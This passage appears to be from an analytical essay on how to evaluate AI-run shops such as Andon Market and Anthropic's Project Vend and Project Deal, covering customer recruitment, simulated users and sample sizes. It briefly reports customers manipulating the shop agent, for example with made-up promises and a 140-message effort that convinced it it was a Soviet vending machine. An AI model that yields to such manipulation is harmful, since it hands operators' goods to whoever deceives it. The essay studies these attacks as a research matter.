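Recruiting outside buyers is the only remedy that adds real customers of the kinds an AI company's office lacks, but it is expensive if the company has to open a shop to reach them. The lease on Andon Market costs $270,000 over three years, before other expenses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders care more about stress-testing the agent and improving their benchmarks than about earning retail margins, so the rent is partly a research cost. They also said they monitor every interaction, which would let them label the requests.

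A public shop may get few requests. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to an SFGATE article, has the words "No Customers" in its full headline. At ten visitors a day, the rent alone would be about $25 per visitor.

Outside customers can also be unusual. In a post from the shop's 13th day, the agent at Andon Market argued that novelty brings people in once and that quality has to bring them back. This suggests reporting first-time and returning customers separately. A refrigerator in an insurance company's office would be an even better test, because the same people would pass it every day, and it would need no lease or shop assistants.

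If customers don't know that an AI runs the shop, they won't be tempted to test it. But if they can chat with the shopkeeper, sooner or later someone will ask whether it is human, and the company will have to lie or end the experiment. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Ethics committees sometimes allow deception in research when the risk is small and the researchers explain it afterwards. In a shop trial, however, the company would be taking customers' money and storing their messages without giving them a chance to refuse to take part.

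A trial that hides the AI might also be a poor guide to future AI shops, since most of their customers will presumably know they are dealing with an AI, and some will haggle because of it. To forecast how those shops will do, a company needs customers who know that the shopkeeper is an AI and have no particular interest in its failure. It could tell them about the AI and the study but, if they agreed in advance, withhold which model they had or which weeks it was measuring. It could also let an agent choose the stock and prices of an ordinary vending machine with no chat. Nobody would have to lie about who is answering messages, but the trial would show nothing about bargaining.

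### Making people pay for what they extract

A company could record what customers talk the agent into giving them and charge them for it at the end of the month. An employee who got a $30 cube free through a made-up promise would owe $30. Honest purchases would cost the same as before.

Requiring staff to pay back concessions would remove the financial reason for tricks, but it would not stop tricks played for fun, such as the emoji sign-off. Somebody would also have to decide which concessions customers deserved, because a person whose parcel came late should not have to pay back the refund.

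The larger problem with charging everyone is that real thieves keep what they take, so the trial wouldn't show how the agent does when people have something to gain. It would make sense to charge in ordinary weeks and let the named testers keep their winnings in testing weeks. The company could then see whether people try harder to exploit the agent when they might get a free cube than when they are doing it for fun.

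A fee per message would be simpler but cruder. At 10 cents each, the 140 messages that persuaded Claudius it was a Soviet vending machine would have cost $14. That might deter someone buying a bag of crisps, but probably not a reporter. It would also discourage honest customers from asking whether their order had arrived.

### Simulated customers built from real logs

Simulated customers cost much less than running a shop and can repeat the same request to every new model. A language model given a description of a real customer can haggle, unlike the formula that Vending-Bench uses to simulate customers. Several recent studies have tested how closely such simulated users resemble people, and the results are a reason not to rely on them alone.

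In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or retail customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. They then tested the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. The simulators tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and accept the agent's mistakes without complaint. On the researchers' 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

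Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the agent on 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never completed with simulated users to tasks it had always completed. This selection fixed the average success rate with simulated users at 50%, not far from the 45.2% with American participants. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on those where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time.

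Chance may explain part of the first gap. The researchers ran each task five times to rate its difficulty, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a 33% chance of failing all five times. This doesn't explain why people did worse on medium-difficulty tasks.

Liu and colleagues gave simulated users the same tasks as the real users in their 1,000 conversations. Most of the simulated users wrote far more than the real users, gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), also found significant differences between people and simulated users in nearly identical settings, along with some similarities.

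| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success on 165 tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Share of messages that were polite (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% with GPT-4o |
| Share of messages that were short (Zhou and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% with GPT-4o |
| Agent's success on 18 tasks, US participants (Seshadri and colleagues) | 45.2% | 50% by design |
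| User's words per conversation (Liu and colleagues) | 150 | 90 to 2,102, depending on the simulator |

The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. With the agent unchanged, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that upgraded its simulated customers and its shopkeeper at the same time could therefore mistake easier customers for a better agent. Fading novelty can cause the same mistake in office trials.

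User simulators improve when they are built from better descriptions of real users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, had a language model describe a user from a real conversation. A second model acted out the description, and a judge compared the result with the original conversation and suggested corrections. After ten rounds, the average similarity score had risen from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The scores come from another language model, though the researchers checked its judgments against people's preferences.

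Their method describes a user's task separately from the user's behaviour. For a shop, an analyst could take one task, such as buying a six-pack of Irn-Bru, and give it to a simulated patient customer, a simulated haggler and a simulated liar. That would measure the agent's average result with each type while everything else stayed the same. But the behaviour has to be modelled on some source, and logs from Anthropic's office would mostly produce simulated Anthropic staff. Logs from ordinary chatbots record a wider range of people, but few of them were trying to buy anything.

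Staff customers probably make an AI shopkeeper look worse at resisting tricks than it would be elsewhere, while polite simulated customers would make it look better. For giveaways, it may be reasonable to guess that the result with ordinary customers would fall between the two. But simulated users can also make an agent look worse than people do, as they did on the hardest retail tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

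### How many requests a comparison needs

Say that a company suspects its agent gives something away in 10% of requests from staff but only 2% from outsiders. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large (the *power* of the test), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.10 − 0.02)²

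The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives about 135 requests per group, or 270 in all. On average, the staff group would contain about 14 giveaways and the outside group about 3. With counts this small, the formula slightly underestimates the number of requests needed, and a common correction raises it to about 162 per group.

The formula also assumes that every request is independent, which is false when the same people keep asking. If each person makes m requests, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are on a scale from 0 to 1, the company has to multiply n by

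1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten requests per person and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8 and the company needs 378 requests in each group, from about 38 people. If nearly all the requests come from a few enthusiasts, even a long log provides little evidence about anyone else.

Reporting results for adversarial requests separately requires an even larger sample. If 10% of requests are adversarial, comparing how two agents handle them takes about 1,350 requests per agent, so that each receives 135 adversarial ones.

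Outside participants need not be expensive at this scale. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study were expected to spend 35 to 40 minutes on four tasks. At that pace, 34 people making four requests each could supply 135 requests in about 23 hours of combined time, which would cost roughly $340 at $15 an hour. However, they would be pretending to be customers unless the company also gave them money to spend and let them keep the goods.

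### Project Deal and random assignment among staff

A trial with only staff can still compare two models fairly if it assigns the models to participants at random. Anthropic did this in Project Deal, its week-long market for employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy. Each person's agent then bargained on Slack without consulting them again. Everyone had a budget of $100, and Anthropic later gave them a gift card for that amount plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

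Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants learned which run was real only after completing a survey, and they did not know how the runs differed. The real run, which used only Opus, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Since each deal involves two people, participants averaged 5.4 deals each.

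In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce.

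Random assignment spread differences in participants' curiosity, income and knowledge of Claude across both models, so there is good evidence that the model, rather than these traits, caused the difference in deals. Anthropic also compared each participant's results across runs and did not treat one person's items as independent.

This does not mean the difference would be the same size for other people. The participants were self-selected, and Anthropic noted that it had not made the market especially competitive or adversarial. It also cautioned that the price estimates might be too high if Opus was better at finding good deals in the first place. The result also does not show that giving everyone Opus would add two deals per person, since some of Opus's gains in a mixed market may have come at the expense of people with Haiku.

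Staff differ in how hard they want to bargain. One participant wanted his agent to be nice because he would be trading with coworkers, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Employees who were happy to take advantage of Claudius may have been more careful with each other, so a sample of staff does not have a fixed level of hostility.

Project Vend could have used the same approach by randomly assigning each employee to an old or a new version of Claudius for a month. If the new version gave away less, fading novelty could not be the reason, because it would have affected both groups of customers equally. The two versions would need separate stock, money and notes, and colleagues could still compare the answers they got. The trial would show which version handled Anthropic's staff better, but not how either would handle an insurance company's staff, or whether the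 gap between them would be as large there.

### What a trial should report about its customers

A few facts would let readers judge how far the results of an office shop apply elsewhere. Anthropic's two Project Vend reports, from June and December 2025, include some of these facts but leave out most of the counts.

| What to report | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customers were and how they came to take part | Employees, "not entirely typical customers" | Employees in three cities, then journalists invited to test the agent |
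| What they knew about the agent and the trial | Not stated directly | Not stated directly |
| Number of customers, and of requests from each | Missing | Missing |
| Share of adversarial requests, and how raters identified them | Missing | Missing |
| Results for good-faith and adversarial business | Anecdotes | A comparison in words |
| When deliberate testing started, slowed or stopped | Began as soon as staff could chat, no end given | Slowed after many months, no date |
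| What customers gained from concessions, in money | Missing | Changes in the number of concessions, no amounts |
| Results for each location | Only one location | Profits combined |

Anthropic could probably fill some of the gaps in the second report from records it already has. Labeling intent would take more work, but raters could still do it if the company has kept the Slack messages.
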